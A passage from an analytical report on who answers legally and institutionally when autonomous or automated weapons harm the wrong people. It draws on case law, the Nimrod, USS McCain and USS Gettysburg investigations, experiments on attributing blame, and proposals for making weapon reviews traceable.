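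Some courts have required less. In its *Galić* judgment (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who launched the munition in dust, knowing about the buses and not caring, might be guilty by that standard. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the legal scholar Marta Bo argues that requiring more than recklessness entrenches a responsibility gap, because prosecution may be impossible even when the unlawful outcome was foreseeable.

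Programmers are harder to convict than commanders because other people's decisions come between their work and the strike. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024) considers when a programmer's conduct is closely enough connected to harm caused by a self-driving car or autonomous weapon, and answers by looking at what the programmer controlled. The Asser Institute's summary of the argument, *In or out of control?*, says that programmers make some of the crucial decisions about how these systems behave, while manufacturers tend to shift responsibility onto end-users who may not fully understand the risks. Bo would use meaningful human control to decide which risks a programmer can be criminally responsible for. On this view, evidence that the programmer knew about the buses would help establish criminal as well as moral responsibility.

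The time between programming and attack creates a further difficulty, because a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict. A programmer may finish the recognition software in peacetime in 2027, for no particular war, and troops may use it in 2031. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack discussed this obstacle in *Mind the Gap* (2014). A prosecutor could answer that the crime is complete only when the munition strikes, during the war, but would still have to connect a design choice to a conflict nobody had foreseen.

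Charging the programmer as an accomplice does not solve the problem, because an accomplice must assist a crime, and there may be none if the operator honestly believed that the bus was a troop carrier. Paola Gaeta has proposed using the doctrine of indirect perpetration, under which a person can commit a crime through someone who does not realise what they are doing. The weapon would take the place of that unwitting person. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* also examines whether the law can treat what a weapon does as the weapon's own "act". Indirect perpetration would suit a programmer who secretly trained the munition to attack ambulances. It would do less about a careless one, because the programmer must still have had the intent that the crime requires.

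For programmers of self-driving cars, Bo considers national offences such as negligent homicide, which require only serious carelessness, but for weapons the chapter deals with war crimes. The same carelessness could therefore lead to a conviction if the program drives a car but not if it guides a munition.

Legal reviewers are even less likely to be convicted. Lawyers can commit war crimes, and an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German judges and justice ministry officials in 1947, but those men had knowingly used the law to carry out atrocities. Under the Rome Statute, an accomplice generally has to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a reviewer who overlooks the dust results in a table has no such purpose.

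Fraud law is a more realistic threat to testers. The US Justice Department reported in 2022 that Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry that supplied steel castings for Navy submarines, had received 30 months in prison for falsifying test results over many years. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had died. The law punishes a lie in a test report more readily than a careless approval that leads to deaths, so the wording of a signed statement matters. An official who signs "The testing was adequate" takes much less legal risk than one who falsely writes "I read the failure rates for all ten conditions", because somebody can disprove the second statement.

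### When a state skips a review, or ignores one

A state can be legally responsible for a breach even if no one had criminal intent. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two main ways of holding humans responsible for violations of humanitarian law. In their summary for SIPRI, the Swedish peace research institute, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin write that everyone agrees humans must remain responsible, but the debate has paid little attention to how this would work in practice.

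Under the general rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act if an action or omission attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. A party to Additional Protocol I that fields a munition without an Article 36 review is therefore in breach even if the munition never hits the wrong target.

It is much less clear that the state would owe the bus passengers' families compensation for skipping the review. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation for that failure because it could not be sure that Serbian action would have averted the killings. A state that skipped a review could similarly argue that its lawyers would have approved the munition anyway.

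Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon is lawful but does not expressly require it to follow its reviewers' advice. An ignored review can still count against the state later, when a court asks whether its forces took feasible precautions in a particular attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that commanders have to decide on the basis of the information "reasonably available" to them. If a review warned about buses in dust, the state had that information, even if it never reached the commander. The state would then find it hard to describe the strike as an honest mistake on its part, even if the commander had acted honestly.

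A government that is party to the Protocol would breach it by not asking its lawyers, even if it thought that was safer. The United States is not a party, so only its own policy rules out this option, though customary law still requires it to take precautions.

Enforcement is weak in either case. Usually another state has to bring the claim, so the families depend on their government's willingness to act for them. Even then, the International Court of Justice can hear the claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

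### Germany after the Kunduz airstrike

German courts faced many of these questions over a strike with ordinary bombs. In September 2009, near Kunduz in Afghanistan, Colonel Georg Klein ordered an attack on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The attack killed scores of people, many of them civilians. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation the following year because Klein had mistakenly believed that only insurgents were near the tankers and therefore lacked the knowledge that the crime requires.

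Relatives of the dead then sued Germany. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claim, holding that the law on compensation for officials' misconduct does not cover the armed forces' combat operations abroad. It also found no culpable breach of duty by Klein. In 2020 the Constitutional Court doubted that the law excludes all operations abroad, but it let the ruling stand. German law thus offers victims slightly more hope than American law, because a future court might let them sue if they can prove that a soldier or official broke a duty. An ignored test report would be useful evidence of such a breach.

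Germany does not seem to have an equivalent of the *Boyle* defence for developers. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It excuses a manufacturer if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but a customer's specifications are not normally legal requirements. It is unknown whether the family of someone killed in a war could rely on the directive.

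The most visible consequences of Kunduz were political. In November 2009, after a newspaper revealed that the defence ministry had withheld information about civilian deaths, the chief of the armed forces and a senior ministry official lost their posts. Franz Josef Jung, who was defence minister at the time of the strike, resigned from the cabinet. None of them had to pay damages or stand trial for the deaths.

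### A developer that said its models were not ready

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a case of a developer publicly warning its customer. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic later refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

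On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. One court granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26, but an appeals court ruled against it on April 8. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

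If the Pentagon later put a commercial model into a munition, and the munition attacked a bus, the developer might not be able to use the *Boyle* defence, because a model sold to everybody resembles the stock helicopter. Its public warning would still help in an ordinary negligence case, since it had told the buyer not to rely on the model for this purpose. Morally, the warning helps only if the company also acts on it, because a company that calls its model too unreliable for a weapon and then supplies it for one knows more about the danger than a company that never checked.

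The warning would also prevent the officials who approved the munition from claiming that they had no reason to doubt the model. But "not reliable enough" is a general statement about the systems of early 2026, with no failure rates and no mention of dust or buses. Officials could respond by testing the model in the conditions where they intended to use it and recording why they thought the results were good enough. The disagreement with the developer would then have produced the understanding that tracing requires. If they instead simply removed the restriction from the contract, they would have knowingly taken a risk.

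It is less certain that other developers will give such warnings. In June, Memorandum 11 directed agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The policy concerns companies that restrict how the government uses their products, and a developer could disclose faults without restricting use. Still, a company that saw Anthropic lose its government business may hesitate to put "not reliable enough" in writing. Under *Boyle*, warning the government helps protect a developer from lawsuits, but a developer that expects *Koohi* to defeat those lawsuits anyway has more to fear from displeasing the government.

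Congress may not see the warnings either. Crowell & Moring report that an executive order of November 20 requires federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their communications with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House or the agency considers privileged. A committee that asked what a developer had told the Pentagon about buses might therefore get no answer.

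### Answering for a signature without a court

If no court can act, accountability depends on whom the institution considers responsible. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not "within the software ...". The official is right that software cannot be held responsible. But the operational chain of command runs from the president through the defense secretary to the commanders in the field, and it does not include the three officials who approve a munition for fielding. The law bars one of them, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, from commanding any forces.

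The statement was a comment to a news outlet, not a legal rule. Congress can still summon the three officials to explain their approval, and the Senate can question them if a president nominates them for another post. A general's next promotion also needs the Senate's consent. Officials who care about their careers may worry more about this scrutiny than about a lawsuit that the government would almost certainly win.

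Lawyers can also face professional discipline for their advice. After the September 11 attacks, the Justice Department lawyers John Yoo and Jay Bybee wrote memoranda that approved harsh interrogation methods. In 2009 the department's ethics office concluded that both had committed professional misconduct, which could have led to disciplinary proceedings and the loss of their licences. In January 2010 a senior official, David Margolis, overruled the office and found only poor judgement, so the department did not refer either man for discipline. But because the lawyers had set out their reasoning at length, the investigators could compare each memorandum with the law and evidence available at the time.

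## When approved systems have failed, whom did the investigations hold to account?

The best documented investigations of approved military systems that failed concern a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in 2006, an American destroyer whose crew lost track of who was steering it in 2017, and an American cruiser that shot down a friendly jet in 2024. None of these investigations was about an autonomous weapon, but in each case the crew was using equipment that had a serious weakness and that they had not chosen. The investigations are therefore a reasonable test of whether those who built, checked or accepted a system are blamed when it fails.

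### A fire hazard with a number

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 servicemen on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached a hot-air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who later led the main investigation, explains in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it started in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

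The design flaws dated from about 1969, when Hawker Siddeley fitted the first hot duct, about 1979, when British Aerospace added another, and about 1989, when it added a permanent refuelling system. The Ministry of Defence had a more recent chance to notice the danger, because regulations of 2002 required a "safety case" for military aircraft, an assessment that identifies potentially catastrophic hazards and sets out how to reduce them. A safety case serves much the same purpose as the test reports and reviews used to approve a weapon.

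Pennington reports in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reprints, describes what each organisation did:

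- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of them was Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.
- QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
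- The ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior person, did not read the reports carefully, and signed off the work. It then classed Hazard H73 as "tolerable".

The danger that killed the crew was therefore already a numbered entry in the file before the fire. The people involved did not pursue it partly because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A long flying record is some evidence of safety, but this one included the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

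Pennington quotes Haddon-Cave's criticism that the officer who signed off the safety case "failed to check carefully and query what he was signing". That officer was in a position to read the reports and ask about H73, so his understanding was sufficient on the weak reading of the tracing condition but not on the strong one. The Nimrod case is a good argument for the strong reading, because a signature from someone who was merely able to find the hazard did not protect the crew.

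### Ten names and no trial

No one was named until three years after the fire. An RAF board of inquiry first spent seven months establishing the probable physical causes. In December 2007 the defence secretary ordered a separate review. Its terms of reference, set out in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, covered the safety case and where responsibility lay.

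Unusually, Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, as The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reported: three from BAE Systems, two from QinetiQ, three from the ministry's Nimrod team, and two senior officers, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger. Cowan and then Pledger had run the ministry's logistics organisation while it tried to cut costs by 20%.

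The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* explains why Haddon-Cave blamed people so senior. In 1998 an RAF team had warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, and officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The cuts then weakened the ministry's safety arrangements. George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that such pressures partly explained Baber's failures but did not excuse them.

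The consequences for those named were slight. The ministry moved Baber and his colleague Wing Commander Michael Eagles to posts with no responsibility for safety. RAF police began investigating both men in December 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that by March 2011 the police had concluded there was enough evidence to charge Baber, but he had retired that January. Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* later reported that he never faced disciplinary action. Investigators told one bereaved family that there was no "realistic prospect" of convicting him.

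Trish Knight, whose son Ben died in the fire, gives part of the explanation in a book that Owen describes. She says an RAF investigator told her that Baber had answered "no comment" to every question and that BAE Systems staff had sent identical letters declining to help. The company replied that its employees had no legal obligation to take part. The ministry paid the families £15 million in compensation.

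The Nimrod's paper trail led to developers and assessors, who were held to account, but without criminal liability. Following that trail required an outsider with access to the file. Pennington points out that the review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers. It worked in the ministry's premises with some of the ministry's staff, but Pennington thinks its conclusions, and its naming of the incompetent, leave no doubt about its independence.

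### The sailors and the steering console

Early on August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The crew steered with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, a touch-screen console from Northrop Grumman.

In a 2019 article for the news organisation ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the accident from Navy records and interviews. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the console after months of mostly false alarms, so he ran it in a backup mode that gave him more direct control. Unlike the normal mode, the backup mode let steering pass from one station to another without sailors at both stations confirming the transfer.

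Sanchez then told one sailor to steer and another to control the speed. During the change, somebody accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, found that the wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The second sailor slowed the ship, but the controls for the two propeller shafts had become unlinked, so only the left one slowed and the ship swung to the left. A small box on the screens showed which station had the steering, in text slightly larger than an ordinary document's. The collision came three minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux's call.

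The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, found that the steering had not malfunctioned. Its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reprints the board's 27 findings, including that the console's design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", that the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and that training had not ensured that the crew could do it.

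The Navy, by contrast, held sailors and their commanders to account. It charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. He received a reprimand and lost $6,000 in pay. Bordeaux lost pay and rank. *McCain second in command found guilty of dereliction charge* (Navy Times, 2018) reports that by February 2018 the Navy had punished 18 sailors from the McCain and the USS Fitzgerald without a trial over the two collisions in summer 2017. The Navy also fired or forced out five commanders above Sanchez, four of them admirals. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed the console or decided to install it, and the Navy chose Northrop Grumman to fit the improved version.

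The investigations thus blamed people high in the chain of command, but not those who had designed, tested or accepted the equipment. An investigation of an autonomous weapon could likewise lead to an admiral's removal, which would look like high-level accountability, without investigators asking who had read the test results.

The case most closely related to operator certification is that of Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler. Butler trained and qualified the sailors who steered the McCain, some of whom had come from a ship without the new console. He had cleared them based on their earlier qualifications, without proper training. Navy Times' *Navy chief gets busted down in rank at McCain collision court-martial* reports that he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and that the judge reduced his rank. The reduction would cost him about $200,000 in retirement pay.

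In Butler's case, investigators held the person who issued a qualification to account, as well as the person who received it. He was partly to blame, since he knew that he had skipped the training. But the charge also accused him of failing to "gain a proper understanding" of the console, on which he had received at most an hour of instruction. The Navy's own investigators concluded that nobody had clearly told crews about the console's "known vulnerabilities". Somebody in the Navy or at the company must therefore have known about them, and that person was a better candidate to hold responsible than Butler.

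The Navy's position also has some support. Sanchez had rejected advice to put extra crew on watch, and the NTSB thinks destroyers should use the backup mode only in emergencies. A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that the accident had no single cause and blamed complacency and overconfidence, among other things. But the Navy later required every captain of a destroyer with this console to divide steering and speed control between two sailors. Sanchez had ordered the same division, though without warning in crowded waters, so the requirement is harder to reconcile with the prosecutions.

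### A cruiser that fired at its own side

The USS Gettysburg, like the USS Vincennes, uses the Aegis combat system, which automates much of the tracking of aircraft and control of weapons. In December 2024, in the Red Sea, the Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets that were returning to their carrier. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected in time, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The ship's captain decided to fire, so Aegis was not operating as an autonomous weapon.

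The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. The ship's crew had mistaken the Navy jets for cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. The data link between ships and aircraft had also deteriorated. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was supposed to defend.

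A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Yet U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, and does not mention software or a supplier.

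The investigators held the captain responsible, though they added that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented his decision. The Navy had relieved him in January 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation as fleet commander, also accepted some blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the carrier group. Few officials put such admissions on record. If he had made that assessment before the ships sailed into combat, it would have met the tracing condition.

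The Navy removed the names and punishments from the public version of the investigation. An officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved", and praised the suppliers for quickly correcting the software. Outsiders cannot tell whether anybody who tested or accepted that software was held to account, though the officer's wording suggests that nobody was.

### Why only one investigation reached the assessors

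The table compares what is publicly known about the three investigations.

| | Nimrod XV230 | USS John S. McCain | USS Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main investigators | RAF board, then an outside barrister | The Navy and the NTSB | The Navy |
| Earlier sign of the weakness | Hazard H73 in the safety case | "Known vulnerabilities" and frequent alarms | Repeated identification failures |
| Could the crew have prevented the accident? | No | Yes | Yes |
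| Developers or assessors whom investigators named | Five, from BAE Systems and QinetiQ | None known | Names withheld |
| Known consequences for individuals | Two officers moved to other posts | Punishments for the crew, removal of five senior commanders | Captain relieved, others secret |

Independence helps an investigation identify who was responsible, but it is not enough. The NTSB was independent of the Navy and identified the console's design as part of the problem. But the board investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign legal fault, so it criticised the design without naming its designer. All seven of its recommendations went to the Navy. Haddon-Cave's terms of reference, by contrast, required him to look for the people responsible.

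Particular people had to sign off the safety case, so he could also find out whether each of them had read the reports. The published findings on the McCain do not identify anyone who vouched that ordinary sailors could use the console safely. Without such a signature, an investigator can establish that the design was poor but may not know whom to ask about it.

The third advantage was access to the record and permission to publish it. Haddon-Cave could compare what BAE Systems had told its customer with the number of hazards the company had left open, and readers could see the comparison. The Navy's investigators presumably had good access to the Gettysburg's records, but the public did not get the names.

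A simpler explanation, unrelated to how the inquiries were run, is that the Nimrod's crew had done nothing wrong and could not have put out the fire, so there was no operator to blame. On the two warships, people had made visible mistakes in the last few minutes. If a Nimrod crew member had opened the wrong valve, investigators might have looked no further than that mistake.

If that is right, the design of an autonomous weapon could influence who gets the blame for it. A strike by a munition that nobody can recall after launch resembles the Nimrod fire, at least in its final minutes, and investigators would have to look at earlier decisions. If the operator has four seconds to abort, investigators have a last human act to examine, as they did on the McCain. A veto that the operator can rarely use in time might therefore do little to protect people on the ground, while doing much to shield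 the officials who approved the weapon from blame.

Naming people can also make it harder to learn what happened, because witnesses who fear prosecution tend to say less. The RAF police found this when they tried to follow up Haddon-Cave's criticisms. Investigators who promise not to assign blame may learn more about what went wrong, but they leave the families without anyone to hold responsible.

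### How much can three cases establish?

Three cases prove very little. In two of them, the public record names no developer or assessor. Even if the three were a random sample of all such investigations, the 95% confidence interval for the true share that name neither would run from about 9% to 99%.

The three cases are not a random sample. They are well known because investigators or journalists wrote a lot about them, which makes it especially hard to judge how much access to approval files matters. If a file stays closed, outsiders cannot tell whether it contained another Hazard H73, so the case never enters the comparison. The three cases also involve two countries, different kinds of equipment and accidents up to 18 years apart.

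The objection rules out any claim about how often blame reaches developers and assessors, but it is less of a problem for claims about what is possible. The Nimrod case shows that a paper trail can lead to them, and the McCain case shows that an official finding of bad design does not always do so. To estimate frequencies, a researcher would have to record whom investigators named in every serious accident of a certain type over, say, twenty years. Redactions like those in the Gettysburg report would leave gaps in the data.

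### Experiments on blame

Experiments avoid the problem of hand-picked cases, because researchers can change one detail of a story and leave the rest alone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports how much people blamed a human, an AI system and its developer for a harm. Average blame for the human fell from about 88 points in one version of the story to 36 in another, a very large difference of 1.8 standard deviations. Blame for the developer was 78 in the first version and 82 in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance among about 160 participants.

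In another comparison, with about 135 participants, the researchers either included the developer in the story or left the developer out. Including the developer did not significantly change how much people blamed the human or the AI. This suggests that people can blame a developer heavily without excusing anyone else, so using reviews and tests to trace responsibility to developers or assessors may not reduce the blame placed on operators. With so few participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate shift in blame.

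In a study from *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), more than 500 participants judged scenarios in which an AI system harmed people, including some in which a patient died. About 41% mentioned the developer or user when explaining how they had judged the machine. These participants blamed the machine less, which accounted for about 6% of the variation in blame once the researchers had set aside the other factors. They also blamed the user slightly more, but this difference accounted for only 1%. Blame for the developer was more closely related to how fair people thought the system was, and blame for the user to how harmful they thought it was.

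Research on partly automated cars comes closer to what happened on the McCain, where poor design and human error combined. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports that when the human and the machine both make mistakes, people put less of the blame on the machine. In one of its studies, 973 Americans judged both the human in the car and either the car, the company or the programmer.

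*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a study in the United States, Japan and Germany based on Robert Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans. Some blame would then shift from the people who had approved the weapon to a machine that cannot explain itself to a court or a family.

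*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises an experiment in which launching a drone strike risked a child's life and cancelling it risked a terrorist attack. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. An operator who aborts a launch because of blowing dust might therefore expect more criticism than one who goes ahead, unless the weapon then hits a bus.

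None of these experiments appears to have varied whether anyone had approved the system beforehand or certified its operator. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues varied what participants heard about testing, but it measured whether they followed advice, not whom they would blame. Most participants in such research are members of the public, who may judge differently from a board of inquiry. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian harm in military teams of humans and AI, calls for more research on how outside adjudicators judge operators. It also suggests that operators may feel less responsible when they defer to the machine.

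Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by describing the strike on the bus to several groups of military lawyers and officers, varying only whether the munition had passed a legal review, whether the operator held a certificate, and whether the file included the dust test results. If participants blamed the operator more when she held a certificate, even when her course had left out dust, the certificate would be helping to create a moral crumple zone. If they blamed the approving official more when the file included the test results, that would be direct evidence that a paper trail can change whom people hold responsible.

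## What changes would make reviews and tests better able to trace responsibility?

Investigators traced part of the blame for the Nimrod fire to people who had signed off the aircraft's safety case, but only after 14 men had died. A better procedure would ensure that someone understands a weapon and accepts responsibility for it before anyone launches it, and would leave a record that outsiders can check. Each of the main proposals would achieve some of this, but each has drawbacks.

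### One officer who owns the risk

After the Nimrod inquiry, the UK Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, whose rules make named "duty holders" personally accountable for the risk to life from military flying. A delivery duty holder usually commands the station or force that flies the aircraft. Above them are an operating duty holder, a more senior commander, and a senior duty holder, normally the head of the service. Duty holders must reduce the risk until further reduction would take grossly disproportionate time, trouble or money, and then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it is not, they must stop the flying or refer the risk upwards.

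American officials in the senior review approve a weapon at two points, whereas a duty holder is responsible for as long as the flying continues. For the loitering munition that mistakes buses for troop carriers in blowing dust, the duty holder might be the commander of the brigade that uses it. That officer could keep it away from roads on dusty days and would know from the day of appointment that they would have to explain any strike on a bus. Someone would therefore feel answerable before the weapon is used. Whether they also understand the weapon depends on how well the testers brief them and how soon they move to another post.

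Personal responsibility can also make officers cautious. In April 2014 the Royal Air Force stopped flying its Air Cadet gliders because it could not confirm that they were airworthy, and many cadets went without gliding for years. In a war, a cautious duty holder could leave troops without a weapon they need. The ministry also designed these rules for accidents such as crashes. Equivalent rules for autonomous weapons would have to define "risk to life" to include foreign civilians near a target.

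The ministry's 2024 rules on *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) also require each main defence organisation to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. This gives investigators a named person, but the officer oversees many systems, from office software to weapons, and may know little about any one of them. The person who owns the risk of the particular munition is more useful for tracing responsibility for a strike.

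### Linking each claim to a test

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for every step. A safety case like the Nimrod's is one kind. For the munition, the main claim might be that forces can safely launch it near desert roads. That might rest on a narrower claim that the munition marks fewer than 2% of buses as targets in blowing dust. To support the narrower claim at 95% confidence, testers need 149 encounters with buses without a mistake. If they have only 30, a reader who follows the claim to its evidence will see that the tests do not support it.

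In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building such arguments about learned software. Engineers argue separately that the safety requirements suit the intended setting, that the data suit the requirements, that the trained program meets the requirements, and that it still meets them inside the larger system. An official can then ask which argument is weakest, a better question than whether testing was "adequate".

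Assurance cases mainly help people understand a weapon and help outsiders check the record. They take a lot of skilled work, and the Nimrod's safety case shows that an organisation can pay for one without anybody reading it properly. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people who operate the aircraft rather than by contractors.

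Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. As a partial remedy, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording the doubts people raised about an argument and how the engineers answered them. These records would also help investigators. For example, if a file shows that someone asked how the weapon would handle buses and got a poor answer, that is good evidence that somebody saw the danger.

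### Telling commanders where the tests stopped

Testers could send a statement of the tested conditions with every weapon. Carmakers already define an "operational design domain" for automated driving, which might limit a feature to motorways in dry weather. For the munition, the statement would list the terrain, weather, vehicles and enemy countermeasures that testers covered, the error rate in each, and the conditions they did not test. The commander and operator would receive the testers' own words, so nobody in between could replace the error rate in dust with an overall average.

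This proposal would probably require the least extra work, because the testers already have the information. The main objection is secrecy. Forces could keep the statement on a protected network and brief crews from it, but operators would then need security clearance to see it. Even with the statement, a commander would still have to judge whether, for example, haze counts as dust.

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on military AI, suggests that commanders write down their decisions too. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. The commander would deliberate beforehand and authorise what the system may do in specified circumstances. The directives are meant for operations that are too fast for a person to follow, or so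 slow that nobody could stay attentive. A directive for the munition might allow it to attack tracked vehicles in a certain valley for 20 minutes and require it to abort if dust obscured the target.

Captains of warships with the Aegis combat system already do something similar. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how they set "doctrine", which determines in advance how the system will respond to different threats. Devitt's proposal would make such decisions easier to trace, since the commander responsible for the attack would have to think through the munition's behaviour before launch and leave a dated document.

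The medical precedent is also a warning. *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will* (2004), by Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider, argues that patients often cannot predict what they will want, do not express it clearly, and write documents that fail to reach the people treating them. A commander who has never seen the munition in dust may do no better. A commander's directive also differs morally from a patient's because it puts people other than its author at risk. It can establish who is responsible for a strike, but it gives no say to the people the strike might harm, such as passengers on a bus.

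### Reviewing human control as well as the weapon

Current legal reviews check a weapon against existing law. In 2017 the campaign group Article 36 proposed that they should also assess whether people can control it. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) contains questions for the reviewer, several of which bear directly on tracing:

- What military objects match the "target profile", the sensor data that the system treats as the sign of a target, and what other objects or people might match it?
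- Can forces limit the area and duration of an attack enough for a commander to judge its likely consequences?
- What does the system report back after launch, and can the commander still deactivate it?
- Beyond the commander's responsibility, what procedures make somebody accountable for the technical performance of the system and its components?

A reviewer could not answer the first question without asking what else looks like a troop carrier, which would bring up the buses. The last question is unusual because it extends beyond the chain of command to the people who built and tested the weapon.

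Article 36 would also require a new review when separate components start working together in a new way. If armed forces take an armed drone that a human controls directly and connect it to a computer that chooses targets, they have created a different system even though the drone has not changed. Software updates could need review for the same reason. These reviews would catch changes that a hardware inspection would miss, but they would add work for reviewers who already struggle to keep up.

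The proposal sets no threshold for sufficient control, as Article 36 acknowledges, so two reviewers could answer every question identically and reach opposite conclusions. The group also thinks that reviewers will have no specific basis for asking these questions unless a new law requires human control. Its 2024 submission to the UN, *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons*, therefore calls for a rule requiring users to sufficiently understand a weapon, including what would trigger it to use force, and for a ban on systems that do not allow this. Russia's delegate took the opposite view at a UN meeting in September 2026, agreeing that human control is important but saying that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting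 Parties*.

### Outside testers, published results and a common standard

Testers are more likely to report bad news if their careers do not depend on the people who want the weapon. The US Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 partly for this reason. Minor (2016), in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, draws similar lessons from other kinds of regulation, suggesting that legal reviews should involve independent bodies, publish some results, reopen automatically when new evidence of harm appears, and establish clear political accountability for the outcome.

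Independent testers need time to learn a system that its developers already know well, and critics such as Defense Secretary Hegseth regard some of their work as duplication. The testers are also responsible only for their own report. If an outside tester discovers the problem with buses, the approving official's ignorance becomes harder to excuse, but the official may still not read the report.

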